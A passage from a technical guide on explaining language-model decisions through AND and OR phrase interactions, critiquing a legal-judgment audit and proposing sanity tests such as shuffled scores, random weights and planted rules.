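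SPEX therefore estimates Fourier coefficients. The coefficient of a set of phrases is half the difference between the average score when an even number of them is visible and the average score when an odd number is. For the pair "not bad", the averages are 0.5 and −1.1, so the coefficient is 0.8. Averaging reduces the noise, so with the same 1,024 scores the typical error would be only 0.0003.

To find the large coefficients, SPEX borrows from the error-correcting codes that protect messages on a noisy line.

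1. It chooses masked versions in a pattern that mixes the coefficients into groups.
2. It changes the pattern in a planned way and records how each group's total changes sign. If a group contains only one large coefficient, the signs reveal which phrases belong to it.
3. It subtracts that coefficient from the other groups, which may leave another large one on its own, and continues until it finds no more.

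The coefficients can be converted back into AND effects. The effect of a set S is (−2)^|S| times the sum of the coefficients of S and all sets that contain it. For "not" and "bad" this gives 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, as before. The conversion also multiplies errors, by 4 for a pair and by 32 for a set of five, so converted effects are less reliable for larger sets. A similar formula turns the coefficients into OR effects. Finding the mixture of AND and OR effects used in the legal audit would require a further search.

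Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering collections, using two models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT. For each text, they compared SPEX's predictions with the model's actual scores on 10,000 randomly masked versions. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the scores up to 20% better than methods that score each word or sentence separately. On short inputs, it was about as good as the best methods that list every interaction up to a set size.

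The main drawback is the number of model runs, about 20,000 for 100 words or sentences. The number grows slowly with length, so 1,000 words or sentences need only about 50% more runs at the same settings. That is still a lot of computing to explain one answer from a large model.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of model runs by about a factor of ten on film reviews and image captions, with equally accurate predictions. It runs the model on randomly masked versions of the input and trains a set of small decision trees to predict the model's scores. It then computes the Fourier coefficients exactly from the trees, which takes little compute. On those two tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

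The main tests used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) runs for an input of n units. That means 768 to 3,072 runs for 64 sentences and 9,216 to 36,864 for 512 words. On 1,000 new masked versions of each input, the predictions were about 15% to 25% better on average than those of a linear model that gives each unit a separate effect. This comparison with another method doesn't show how accurate the explanation of a particular contract will be, so an auditor has to measure accuracy on that contract.

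The trees work well because when a set of phrases has a strong coefficient, its smaller subsets tend to have one too. On 20 inputs from each of two tasks, Butler and colleagues took the sets with the strongest coefficients and removed one phrase from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest. Part of this pattern may come from how the Fourier form represents AND interactions. In the example with three phrases, a single AND effect produced eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for every possible subset. Strong coefficients for smaller sets therefore don't show that the phrases have strong effects in smaller groups.

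In simulations, the trees did poorly when a few strong interactions occurred without such families. Butler and colleagues also warn that if the trees predict the model badly, the interactions they give may not represent the model's reasoning. SPEX can also fail when the model has many moderate interactions instead of a few strong ones.

*SPEX* also reports that its interactions agreed with human annotations better than rival methods did. The annotators had marked which sentences a reader needs to answer each question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these labels list the pieces without showing how they combine, so they are a weak check on a method meant to find combinations. It also notes that SPEX has been tried on only a handful of datasets. The tests on new masked versions are better evidence of whether the interactions describe the model.

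Those tests include almost no versions that resemble the complete text, because a random masked version hides each word with a probability of one half. For a review of 256 words, nearly all such versions hide between 104 and 152 words. A method could therefore score well and still be wrong about the effect of removing one sentence from a contract, which is often what an auditor wants to know. To fix this, testers can set aside a second group of test versions that hide only one to three phrases, and report the accuracy on each group separately.

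## What exact match and sparsity prove

Chen and colleagues base their claim that their legal audit is faithful on two properties of the interactions. The first is exact match, where the effects add up to the model's score on every masked version of the case. The second is sparsity, where few effects are far from zero. If these properties show that the effects are the model's own patterns, an auditor can treat a large effect for "with a shovel" as a fault in the model. Otherwise, the effect may be an artefact.

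### Exact match holds for any numbers

The proof for AND effects starts with the masked version in which only the phrases in a set T are visible. Its predicted score is the sum of the effects of all subsets of T. Each effect is itself a sum of scores with plus and minus signs, so the score of every smaller version appears in the prediction more than once. If a smaller version lacks two of the phrases in T, its score appears once with a plus sign (for adding back neither phrase), twice with a minus sign (for adding back one of them) and once more with a plus sign (for adding back both). These terms cancel, and the same happens for any number of missing phrases, because there are as many ways to add back an even number of them, including zero, as an odd number. Only the score of T itself is left.

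The proof for OR effects is the same, except that hidden and visible phrases are swapped. The AND part and the OR part add up to the full score, so the combined explanation matches too.

The proof holds for any scores, whether or not a language model produced them. For example, the digits 4, 9, 1 and 7 from a telephone number can serve as the scores for "not bad" with neither word visible, only "not", only "bad", and both. The starting score is then 4, and the AND effects are +5 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 7 − 9 − 1 + 4 = +1 for the pair. Adding the effects to the starting score reproduces the other three scores exactly: 4 + 5 = 9, 4 − 3 = 1 and 4 + 5 − 3 + 1 = 7. The explanation even looks sensible, since "bad" lowers the score, although no model produced these scores.

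Exact match therefore cannot distinguish a trained model from noise. The audit includes an experiment that confirms the match on all masked versions, but when the full list of effects is used, such an experiment can only reveal a programming error.

Li and Zhang, who helped build the theory, raised this problem in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023). They warned that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the scores. They also trained small networks on data with random labels or very noisy inputs, and those networks' outputs still split exactly into effects. So they looked for further evidence, such as the same effects recurring across inputs and models.

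Exact match guarantees that the full list of interactions loses no information about the scores, but it doesn't show how the model computed them. For example, 7 + 5 equals 12, but someone who wrote down 12 may have added 10 and 2.

### Several explanations can match equally well

With AND effects alone, ten phrases give 1,024 numbers (including the starting score) to match 1,024 scores, and only one solution exists. With both kinds of effect, there are 2,048 numbers for the same 1,024 scores, so the method can set about half of the numbers freely.

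Chen and colleagues illustrate this in their 2024 paper with a function of five inputs. It adds one point if inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all present, one if 2 and 3 are, one if 3 and 4 are, and one if 4 or 5 is. Three AND effects and one OR effect explain it exactly. Six AND effects also do, because "4 or 5" is the same as +1 for input 4, +1 for input 5 and −1 for the pair. The absolute effects add up to 4 in the first explanation and 6 in the second, so preferring a small total means choosing the first. That is also the rule Chen and colleagues wrote down, but nobody has such a rule to compare with for a language model.

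Even the smallest possible total can leave several explanations. The "not bad" scores used to introduce the calculation were 0, −0.2, −2.0 and 1.0, and the smallest total was 5.0. These two explanations both reach it:

| Effect counts when | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| "not" is visible | 0 | +1.8 |
| "bad" is visible | −1.8 | 0 |
| both are visible | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| at least one is visible | −0.2 | −2.0 |
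| Total absolute size | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Explanations A and B both match all four scores using three nonzero effects. In A, "bad" has a strong negative effect of its own and "not" has none, while in B, "not" has a strong positive effect and "bad" has none. An auditor checking whether the model reacts to "bad" by itself would get opposite answers. The choice between A and B also affects how much of the explanation counts as reliable when the auditor scores it against expert labels.

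Ties like this may partly explain why two extractions from the same BERT model shared only 21% of their strongest interactions. The total absolute size is a convex function of the adjustable numbers γ, shaped like a bowl, perhaps with a flat bottom. It has no local minima above its lowest value, so the search can't have ended in different ones, as Chen and colleagues suggest it did. The two runs can differ only because several explanations tie for the smallest total or because the search stopped too early.

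An auditor can use linear programming, a standard optimization technique, to find the true minimum and the lowest and highest value that each effect takes among all explanations with that minimum. For "not bad", the effect of "bad" ranges from −1.8 to 0 and the effect of "not" from 0 to +1.8. The AND effect of the pair ranges from +1.2 to +3.0. Because it is positive in all of these explanations, the auditor can report it with much more confidence than either single-word effect.

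### The conditions for sparsity

Sparsity is stronger evidence than exact match because many tables of numbers do not have it. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that AND effects are sparse under three conditions:

- Sets above a certain size have no effect. In their tests with ten words the limit was nine, which excludes only the set of all ten.
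- The average score does not fall as more phrases become visible.
- The average score does not collapse when phrases are hidden. Measured from the starting score, the average with m′ phrases visible must be at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m visible, where m′ is the smaller number. If p = 1, hiding half the phrases may cost up to half the score. If p = 1.5, it may cost up to 65%.

Under these conditions, the number of salient effects of each order grows roughly as n^p, where n is the number of phrases, as long as positive and negative effects do not largely cancel. The number of possible effects grows much faster, as 2^n.

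Ren and colleagues tested this on 1,000 sentences with three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. The value of p was around 0.9 to 1.5, and between 84.5% and 89.9% of the sentences met the second condition. On average, about 29, 51 and 30 of the 1,024 effects were salient in the three models, respectively, well below the average theoretical limits of 198, 293 and 184. Sentences that did not meet the second condition had more salient effects, for example 66 compared with 30 in Aquila-7B, but 66 out of 1,024 is still sparse, so the conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary.

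The 2026 version by Zhang and colleagues covers AND and OR effects together and has two conditions. Let a_k be the average score with k phrases visible. This average must rise with every additional phrase, and it must rise smoothly:

|a_(k+2) − 2a_(k+1) + a_k| ≤ C/n

The left side is the difference between the average's rise at one step and its rise at the next, and C is a constant. If the average rises by 0.1 and then by 0.6, the difference is 0.5, so with ten phrases C must be at least 5.

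The limit on the number of salient effects comes from simple counting. If all the absolute effects add up to 10, no more than 100 of them can exceed 0.1. The averages do not reveal this total directly, because they depend only on the net effect of each order, after positive and negative effects have cancelled. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide by η, the share of the total that survives the cancellation:

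maximum number of salient effects = M / (η × ε)

M is the smallest total of net effects that fits the averages, and ε is the threshold for a salient effect. Suppose M is 1 and ε is 0.02. The limit is then 133 effects if η is 0.376, the average for the language models tested, and 500 if η is 0.1.

When positive and negative effects cancel, the theorem's limit on the number of strong effects can be too high to be useful. Suppose ten phrases each add 1 to the score, and of the 210 sets of four phrases they form, half have an effect of +5 and half have an effect of −5. The effects of these sets cancel, so the average score still rises by exactly 1 per phrase. This function meets every condition in both versions of the theorem, yet it has 220 strong effects. The limit is so high here because η is below 0.01.

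Zhang and colleagues have no theory that predicts the size of η. They measured it from the extracted interactions and found it above 0.1 for more than 96.6% of the inputs to language models. That is reassuring for those inputs, but an auditor has to compute the interactions before knowing whether the theorem limits their number. The conditions on the averages are easier to check, since ten phrases give only eleven averages. They are worth checking in a case like Andy's, where "death" lowers the score by about 1.

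### Where sparsity fails

Ren and colleagues list several kinds of function that have many AND effects. One is an OR relation among many inputs, such as recognising the sky from any of many blue patches. Adding OR effects to the explanation removes the need for many AND effects in this case. Another is a periodic function, such as the sine of the sum of the inputs.

A score can also depend on whether the number of visible phrases is odd or even. Suppose the score is 1 when the number is odd and −1 when it is even. Every set of phrases then has a nonzero AND effect, and the effect of all ten together is −1,024, although the score itself is always 1 or −1. Ren and colleagues consider such functions untypical of classification, but language has small versions of them, because each added negation can reverse a sentence's meaning.

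This odd-or-even score has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient. The earlier example was the opposite case, with a single AND effect among three phrases but eight Fourier coefficients. Sparsity depends on the form of the explanation as well as on the model. A short list of AND and OR effects is a compact description of the scores, but the model may compute its answer in some other way.

Noise also destroys sparsity, because AND effects magnify the errors in the scores. If each score has an independent error with variance σ², the effect of k phrases has an error variance of 2^k × σ², because it adds and subtracts 2^k scores and their variances add either way. Each extra phrase therefore multiplies the typical error by about 1.4. With the earlier error of 0.01 per score, the typical error is about 0.014 for one phrase, 0.04 for four and 0.057 for five. The threshold in Andy's case was about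 0.05, so this noise would push more than a third of the five-phrase effects over it, even if their true values were all zero. OR effects have the same problem.

A fixed model gives practically the same score every time it is run on the same text, so "noise" here mainly means small, irregular changes in its score on odd masked texts. Chen and colleagues (2024) handle this by letting the explanation miss each score by up to 2% of the difference between the scores for the complete and the fully masked text. Zhang and colleagues allow a similar error. This is sensible, because hundreds of effects that describe irregularities would not be useful. But the match is then only approximate, and the search can use the permitted error to absorb anything that would make the explanation less sparse.

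### How to read the 2026 results

The 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions that Zhang and colleagues report are model-wide averages. For language models, 2,048 effects were possible. Sparsity stayed fairly stable across language models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sparsity is an intrinsic principle of what networks learn. Their counts are not directly comparable with the audit's, because Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 2% of an average score difference, while the audit uses 5% of the largest effect.

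The R² of 0.997 for the 100 strongest effects leaves 0.3% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 5.5% of the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores for a text have a standard deviation of 2, the typical error is 0.11, twice the threshold in Andy's case. The predictions also include a constant that corrects their average error.

To interpret these figures, a reader needs to know what the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. Three comparisons would help.

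1. **Shuffled scores.** Assign the scores of a text to its masked versions at random and extract the interactions again. The R² will not be zero, because choosing the 100 strongest effects afterwards favours lucky ones. For 1,024 independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the 100 largest Fourier coefficients explain about 43% of the variance. The figure for AND and OR effects has to come from running the extraction.
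2. **An untrained network.** Use the same architecture with random weights. Its average scores might also rise smoothly, and then its effects could be sparse although it has learned nothing. The proof does not depend on the architecture, and Zhang and colleagues expect similar patterns in other black-box systems. Comparing trained models of different sizes cannot settle whether training matters.
3. **Single phrases only.** Predict the scores from ten separate phrase effects and a constant. If this already gives an R² of 0.95, most of the 0.997 has little to do with combinations of phrases.

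The shuffled scores and the untrained network must go through every step that favours sparsity in the real model's analysis. The legal audit has two such steps. Chen and colleagues chose the split between AND and OR effects to make the explanation sparse, and they trained the masking vectors to produce the sparsest interactions. Their finding that only about 0.5% of the effects were salient is partly a result of these choices. After the same treatment, a real model should give a clearly shorter list of salient effects than either comparison.

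### What the discarded effects add up to

In the punch case, SaulLM's 50 strongest effects had a total size of about 3.9, and the other 1,998 had a total of about 10. The average for the weaker effects was reported as 0.005, which could be rounded from anything between 0.0045 and 0.0055, so their total is between 9 and 11. The 50 strongest effects therefore make up between 26% and 30% of the total size of all effects. For BAI-Law-13B, the Chinese legal model in the audit, the reported averages were 0.048 for the 50 strongest effects and 0.004 for the rest. The strongest total 2.4 and the rest between 7 and 9, so the strongest make up between 21% and 26%.

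The small effects partly cancel, so they matter less than these totals suggest. If the signs of SaulLM's 1,998 small effects were random, their sum would typically be at least 0.005 × √1,998 ≈ 0.22. That is about three times the 0.07 effect for "anger", which Chen and colleagues present as an example of unreliable reasoning. The true sum could be smaller if the effects cancel more closely, or larger if they tend to have the same sign.

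The same calculation applies to a single phrase. Removing it from the full text switches off every AND effect that includes it, and about 500 of these are small. If their signs were random, they would typically add up to at least 0.005 × √500 ≈ 0.11. The largest effect in this case was 0.79, so the audit's threshold was about 0.04. A phrase that appears in no salient interaction could therefore change the score by more than many phrases that do appear.

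The auditor can check this from the table, without any interactions, by subtracting the score without the phrase from the score of the complete text. Dropping small effects is still reasonable when looking for patterns among a thousand scores, since many of them may be noise, but the table is better for questions about particular phrases.

### One way of describing the model

Zhang and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network does, and that their method projects the network's patterns onto these interactions. They say the result is "not fully equivalent to the true function" but is a concise and intuitive way to look at it.

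This fairly describes what exact match and sparsity support, but it is weaker than the same paper's claim that interactions can be regarded as the network's basic inference patterns. The legal audit depends on that stronger claim when it counts how many of a model's inference patterns are wrong, because another equally exact description would contain different patterns and could give a different count.

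In 2023, Ren and colleagues wrote that using interactions to distinguish memorisation from logical reasoning was an unsolved problem. Neither exact match nor sparsity solves it, which is another reason to doubt the audit's conclusion about memorised weapon words.

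## Testing the method on models whose behaviour is known

Phrase-interaction explanations can exactly match any table of numbers, and the search favours sparse ones, so an auditor needs tests that an artefact could fail. The most direct test is to run the method on a model that follows a known rule and see whether the explanation contains that rule. Two easier tests, which don't require a known rule, are to check whether the same interactions recur in other inputs and models, and whether the findings change when random weights replace the trained ones.

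### Interactions that return in other inputs

To check that the effects were more than a product of the calculation, Li and Zhang looked for the same strong, or "salient", interactions in different inputs. They trained networks on tables, images and point clouds (sets of points that trace the surface of an object). For each category, they made a "dictionary" of the most frequent salient interactions. With 30 to 100 entries, a dictionary usually covered at least 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in an input. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with dictionaries of 100 entries, which covered 83.0% for photographs of faces with glasses and 68.7% for point clouds of motorbikes.

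A random dictionary with the same mix of interaction sizes would be a fairer comparison for these results than a fully random one. Each face and each motorbike had nine parts, which allow 1,022 AND and OR interactions. The results look strong against a fully random dictionary of 100, which would cover about 10% of the salient interactions. But only 90 of the possible interactions involve one or two parts, and a list of those 90, made without looking at any network, would cover most salient interactions if these were mainly small. Neither study describes setting aside new inputs for the measurement, and a dictionary naturally fits the inputs it came from better than new ones.

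This test is also harder to run on text, because most criminal cases have nothing that corresponds to "with a shovel", whereas every face has a nose. An auditor could write 20 versions of Andy's case with the same structure but different names, weapons and injuries. The second attacker's weapon should then have a similar effect in each.

Li and Zhang also checked whether an interaction pushes the score in the same direction each time. They measured the share of inputs in which it had its more common sign, and the average was usually above 0.8. This share cannot fall below 0.5, and an interaction that appears in three inputs would average 0.75 if its signs were random. In a legal audit, a high value can indicate a flaw in the model. A model whose score for "Assault" rises whenever a shovel is mentioned would get 1.0, which is higher than the value for a model whose score depends on who held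 the shovel.

Their experiments with corrupted data are more convincing. They trained small networks to locate a device from wifi signal strengths, giving random labels to a growing share of the training examples in some runs and adding growing amounts of noise to the inputs in others. Both changes reduced the dictionary's coverage and made the signs less consistent. The extraction method was the same throughout, so the difference came from what the networks had learned. Interactions that fail to transfer can still be faithful, though, because a network that memorises a mislabelled example does depend on the peculiarities of that example.

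Li and Zhang also built a shortcut into a set of bird photographs by colouring all the birds blue and the backgrounds red. As expected, networks trained on these pictures relied little on combinations of image patches, because a single patch reveals the colour. But hiding a patch removes both its colour and its shape, so the explanation cannot show which mattered. A reader who did not know about the colouring would see a simple explanation with no sign of a shortcut.

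### Interactions that return in other models

Two networks that learn the same task separately may learn some of the same patterns. Li and Zhang compared pairs of networks, some with the same design but different starting weights, others with different designs. They measured the share of the first network's salient interactions that were also salient in the second. This share rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 as they limited the first network's interactions to stronger ones. For random sets of interactions, it was usually below 0.05.

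Here too, the random comparison is too easy to beat. Suppose two unrelated networks each have 20 salient AND interactions among ten phrases. If each interaction could involve any of the 1,023 possible sets of phrases, about 2% would match by chance. If they all involve one or two phrases, there are only 55 possible sets, and about 36% would match. Compared with 36%, an overlap of 0.95 is still impressive, but 0.5 is much less so.

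Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to language models in 2026. They paired Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. An interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. They report a high proportion of shared interactions in both model pairs, with the highest proportion for single phrases and pairs of phrases.

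Some of this agreement comes from the design. The researchers explained only tokens that both models ranked first, so they selected cases where the models already agreed. They also extracted the interactions from both models together, using a method from the 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues. This joint search puts most of its penalty on the larger of the two models' effects for each set of phrases. If one model has an effect of 2 for a set, giving the other an effect of up to 2 for the same set adds little to the penalty. When several explanations of a model tie, as in the "not bad" example, the search will therefore tend to pick the one that resembles the other model's explanation.

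Chen and colleagues designed joint extraction to find interactions that two models share, and it found more of them than separate extraction did. An auditor can measure how much agreement the search itself creates by running joint extraction on one model's real scores and a shuffled copy of the other model's scores. The agreement between the two real models has to be well above that figure.

Even very similar networks can share less than half of their interaction effects. Zhang and colleagues trained two image networks of the same design on separate halves of one dataset. The first network shared 42.7% of its positive interaction effects with the second, and 31.6% of its negative ones. The shared proportion was usually above 70% for single patches but only 32.75% for sets of six. The unshared effects may come from overfitting, where a network learns accidental patterns in its training data,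 or from the extraction method, but this comparison cannot distinguish between them.

Transfer is good evidence against artefacts that vary from run to run, such as noise or an arbitrary choice between tied explanations. It is weak evidence against artefacts that masking causes in every model, because two models may make the same guess from a nearly empty text. Transfer also does not show that a model reasons soundly. Two models trained on similar legal texts can both learn to associate weapons with assault, and the effect of Bob's shovel would then appear in both.

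### Replacing what the model has learned with random numbers

An explanation that stays the same when the model's training is removed or scrambled cannot show what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test heat maps of images in two ways. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They compared the heat maps from these altered networks with those from the properly trained network.

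Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which trace a network's output back to the pixels, failed. Their maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without a trained model. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, Integrated Gradients, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had become random, and the ranking of pixels by absolute effect stayed similar. But when the ranking took account of signs, the similarity vanished almost at once. An auditor who compares only which phrases appear in two explanations could miss the same kind of change, so the comparison should include the signs and sizes of the effects.

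Later work showed that the outcome also depends on how the test is set up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depend on how the tester randomises the weights. One possible reason is that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to some explanations.

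The basic random-weights test is too easy for interactions to pass, because the full list of effects must match the model's scores exactly and so changes whenever the scores change. Random weights are more useful for checking general claims about the list, such as the claim that it consists mostly of simple interactions.

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to such a test, although its subject is how interactions change during training. The study tracked several image networks, a point-cloud network and BERT. Before training, medium-order interactions dominated. Training first weakened these and strengthened the simple ones, then added more complex interactions as the networks began to overfit.

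Pure noise gives a pattern similar to the one at the start of training. Ten phrases form 252 sets of five, 210 of six and 120 of seven, while the typical error of an AND effect grows by a factor of about 1.4 with each added phrase. The number of sets multiplied by the typical error peaks at six phrases. The change to simple interactions is therefore evidence that the method responds to training. But Ren and colleagues compared only the total strength of interactions for each number of phrases, so their result cannot confirm any particular interaction.

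*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) found that the medium-order pattern can also return in the new interactions that networks acquire during overfitting. If an audit finds many medium-order interactions, the cause may be noise in the scores or memorised detail, and either warrants a closer look.

A poorly chosen threshold can invalidate a randomisation test on a language model. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each token a probability of roughly 1 in 32,000, or log-odds of about −10.4, whatever the text. The effects are therefore tiny, but some will still pass the legal audit's threshold, because that threshold depends on the largest effect. The auditor should instead apply the trained model's threshold, as a fixed number, to the random model.

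### Planting a shortcut in the training data

A planted shortcut gives the tester a known answer to compare with the explanation. The tester adds a feature that predicts the label to the training data, trains a model, checks that the model uses the feature, and then looks for it in the explanation. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposed a protocol and two metrics for doing this with text classifiers. It tested many configurations of four popular methods that highlight input words. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed found shortcuts better than recommended ones, so a method's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it finds shortcuts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also tested word-scoring methods as shortcut detectors, and built a new detector from the attention components that respond to shortcuts.

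*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) ran such a test on models that combine images and text, planting a marker in some images and a line beginning "Site:" in some texts as shortcuts. In one dataset, the line raised the share of the prediction that the method credited to the text from 41.2% to 72.9%. Across the experiments, the method flagged all the image-shortcut cases and 73.8% of the text-shortcut cases, with no false alarms on inputs without a shortcut. However, each group had at most 15 inputs, and zero false alarms in 15 inputs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 18%.

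*Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image models on data with four different shortcut rates and checked whether the effects credited to real image features fell as the models relied more on the shortcut. This is a harder test than finding one strong shortcut, because the sizes of the effects have to change with the models' behaviour. With only four points, though, a correlation must reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

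Planting an effect in the scores takes fewer resources than training a model. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) took three language models' answers under different personas and shifted those for chosen combinations of attributes by a known amount. It then measured how many of the planted interactions each method found and how many of the interactions that method reported were correct.

An auditor could do the same with phrases by adding 0.5 to the score of every version of Andy's case in which both "with an axe" and "bit" are visible. With ten phrases, that changes 256 of the 1,024 scores and requires no new model runs. If the extraction works, the AND effect of the pair should rise by about 0.5 and little else should change. Repeating the test with smaller amounts shows the weakest effect the method can find. This checks the calculation and the search, but not the masking, because the auditor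 adds the effect after the model has run on the masked texts.

### AND and OR rules in language models

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) planted rules in the instructions to a new type of language model that chooses among fixed answers without writing text. In a typical case, a medical note about a minor sunburn contained the out-of-place word "saffron", and the instructions told the model to classify any note with that word as an emergency. Other rules required both of two code words (AND), or at least one of two or three (OR). Without a rule, the models gave these notes less than a 2% chance of being emergencies.

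Before testing the explanations, Delaunay checked whether the models followed the rules. Models with at least 3 billion parameters did so in about 84% to 96% of cases. The smallest model, with 0.42 billion, never followed them in one question format and followed them in only 7% of cases in the other. For that model, an explanation that left out the rule would usually have been correct. Delaunay therefore explained only cases where the model had followed the rule.

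Deletion effects did poorly on OR rules, because removing one code word changes little while another remains. With two code words, only 64% of the words that ranked highest by deletion effect were code words, compared with 97% to 99% for Shapley values. To tell the rules apart, Delaunay took the five highest-ranked words in each note and used 32 versions of the text to compute an interaction for every pair. This kind of interaction is positive for an AND rule and negative for an OR rule, where the second word adds nothing.

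The results depended on the scale of the score.

| Planted rule | Recovered using probabilities | Recovered using log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two words (AND) | 100% | 91.1% |
| Either of two words (OR) | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Any of three words (OR) | 82.5% | 96.3% |

Under an OR rule, the probability is close to 1 once one code word is visible, which makes the planted pair hard to distinguish from other pairs. Using log-odds reduces this problem but magnifies differences between very small probabilities. For example, a change from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the log-odds. Under an AND rule, the answer is unlikely in every version missing one or both code words, so these irrelevant changes can hide the rule. The legal audit also uses log-odds, so it may have the same weakness with AND patterns.

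Delaunay also tested whether the interactions helped other models predict one model's decisions on 55 notes, 30 of which contained only some of the code words. Adding the signs of the pair interactions to ordinary word scores raised the accuracy of one predictor, Gemma4-31B, from 80.0% to 98.2%. A second predictor also improved clearly, but the other two gained little or nothing, so the signs held useful information about the decisions that not every predictor could use.

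These results are the closest to a test of phrase interactions in current language models, but the models read the rules in their instructions instead of learning them in training. The calculation covered only pairs among five preselected words. Unlike the legal audit, it did not split the score into AND and OR parts, so it did not test how well that split works.

### A minimal test set

An auditor with access to a model's weights can fill these gaps with a few modified copies of the model. Each trained copy learns its rule from invented criminal cases, and the auditor then explains new cases with the same phrase sizes, masking, score and search as in the real audit. The AND and OR rules use two harmless details, such as "in a red scarf" and "near the fountain", so that only the trained rule makes the model react to them.

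| Copy of the model | What it does | Result the method should give |
|---|---|---|
| AND rule | Answers "Fraud" only if both details appear | A strong positive AND effect for the pair, and almost none for either detail alone |
| OR rule | Answers "Fraud" if either detail appears | A strong positive OR effect for the pair, and almost none for either detail alone |
| Wrong-person shortcut | Answers "Assault" if anyone has a weapon | A strong positive effect for the other person's weapon |
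| Correct-person rule | Answers "Assault" only if the defendant has a weapon | No salient effect for the other person's weapon |
| Random weights | Has learned nothing | No effect above the trained model's threshold |

For example, suppose the log-odds of "Fraud" are +3 when the rule applies and −3 otherwise. The AND copy should give one AND effect of +6, and the OR copy one OR effect of +6. For each copy, this is the only explanation with the smallest total size, so the search should find it.

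This changes if one of the details has an effect of its own. Suppose that in the AND copy the scarf also lowers the score by 1. The expected explanation is −1 for the scarf and +6 for both details, a total size of 7. But an explanation with +1 for the fountain, +5 for both details and −1 for at least one of them also matches every score and has a total size of 7. This second explanation omits the scarf's own effect and wrongly includes one for the fountain. An auditor should include such a case and check whether the method reports the tie, because real phrases often have effects of their own.

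The two weapon copies are the most relevant to Andy's case. For both, the auditor explains cases where only the other person has a weapon. A useful method should show a strong effect in the copy with the shortcut and none in the copy with the correct rule. If it shows a strong effect in both, the effect of "with a shovel" in the real audit may come from the nearly empty versions of the text, and it does not show that the model misjudges complete cases. Before running this test, the auditor needs to confirm on complete cases that the copy with the correct rule has learned it, by checking that its answer changes when the weapon is moved from one person to the other.

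A few successes are not enough to trust the method. If it finds the planted rule in 59 cases out of 59, the auditor can be 95% confident that it finds such rules at least 95% of the time. With ten phrases per case, testing 59 cases takes 60,416 model runs for each copy. The auditor should also train copies on data in which the rule holds only some of the time, since a method that finds a rule that always holds may still miss a weak tendency.

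Someone who knows the planted rule will easily find it in a list of 50 interactions, but a real auditor does not know what to look for. The person reading the explanations should therefore not know which copies of the model have a planted rule, and some copies should have none. The number of faults this person reports in the clean copies gives the false-alarm rate.

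## Having experts label the phrases

An interaction explanation can show that "with a shovel" raised the score for "Assault", but not whether it should have. To judge that, the auditor needs a separate list of which phrases should matter and which should not. In the legal audit, Chen and colleagues got this list from lawyers.

### Relevant, irrelevant and forbidden phrases

Two senior experts chose the ten phrases in each case, and then 16 legal experts and volunteers gave each phrase one of three labels.

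- **Relevant** phrases are closely related to the judgment or contribute to it directly. In Andy's case, these are "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured".
- **Irrelevant** phrases describe the defendant but do not directly contribute to the judgment. The examples are "morning" and "had an argument".
- **Forbidden** phrases are sensitive but misleading, usually because they describe what somebody else did. Here they are "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death".

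These definitions leave room for argument. A quarrel that leads to an attack is closely related to the judgment but is not a direct reason for it. The labelling guide settles such cases with an example in which Andy stabs Bob to death "during a conflict". The conflict may have influenced Andy, but the guide labels it irrelevant because the stabbing is the direct reason for the judgment of murder. An earlier version of the audit, *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* (2024), uses the same example and labels but different definitions, describing forbidden words as common in legal cases and likely to lead to seriously wrong logic. The examples are therefore a better guide to the labels than the definitions.

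The line between irrelevant and forbidden is also unclear. In a robbery case from the audit, all 16 voters labelled the victim's occupation, "a judge", as irrelevant. Yet Chen and colleagues treat its effect on the score as a sign of discrimination, which suggests that it must not affect the judgment and should be labelled forbidden. The choice affects the scoring because one forbidden phrase makes a whole AND interaction unreliable, while an irrelevant one does not.

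### How the 16 voted

The majority decided each label. These are the votes for Andy's case:

| Phrase | Relevant | Irrelevant | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| morning | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| had an argument | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| chased | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| with an axe | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| bit | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| slightly injured | 16 | 0 | 0 |
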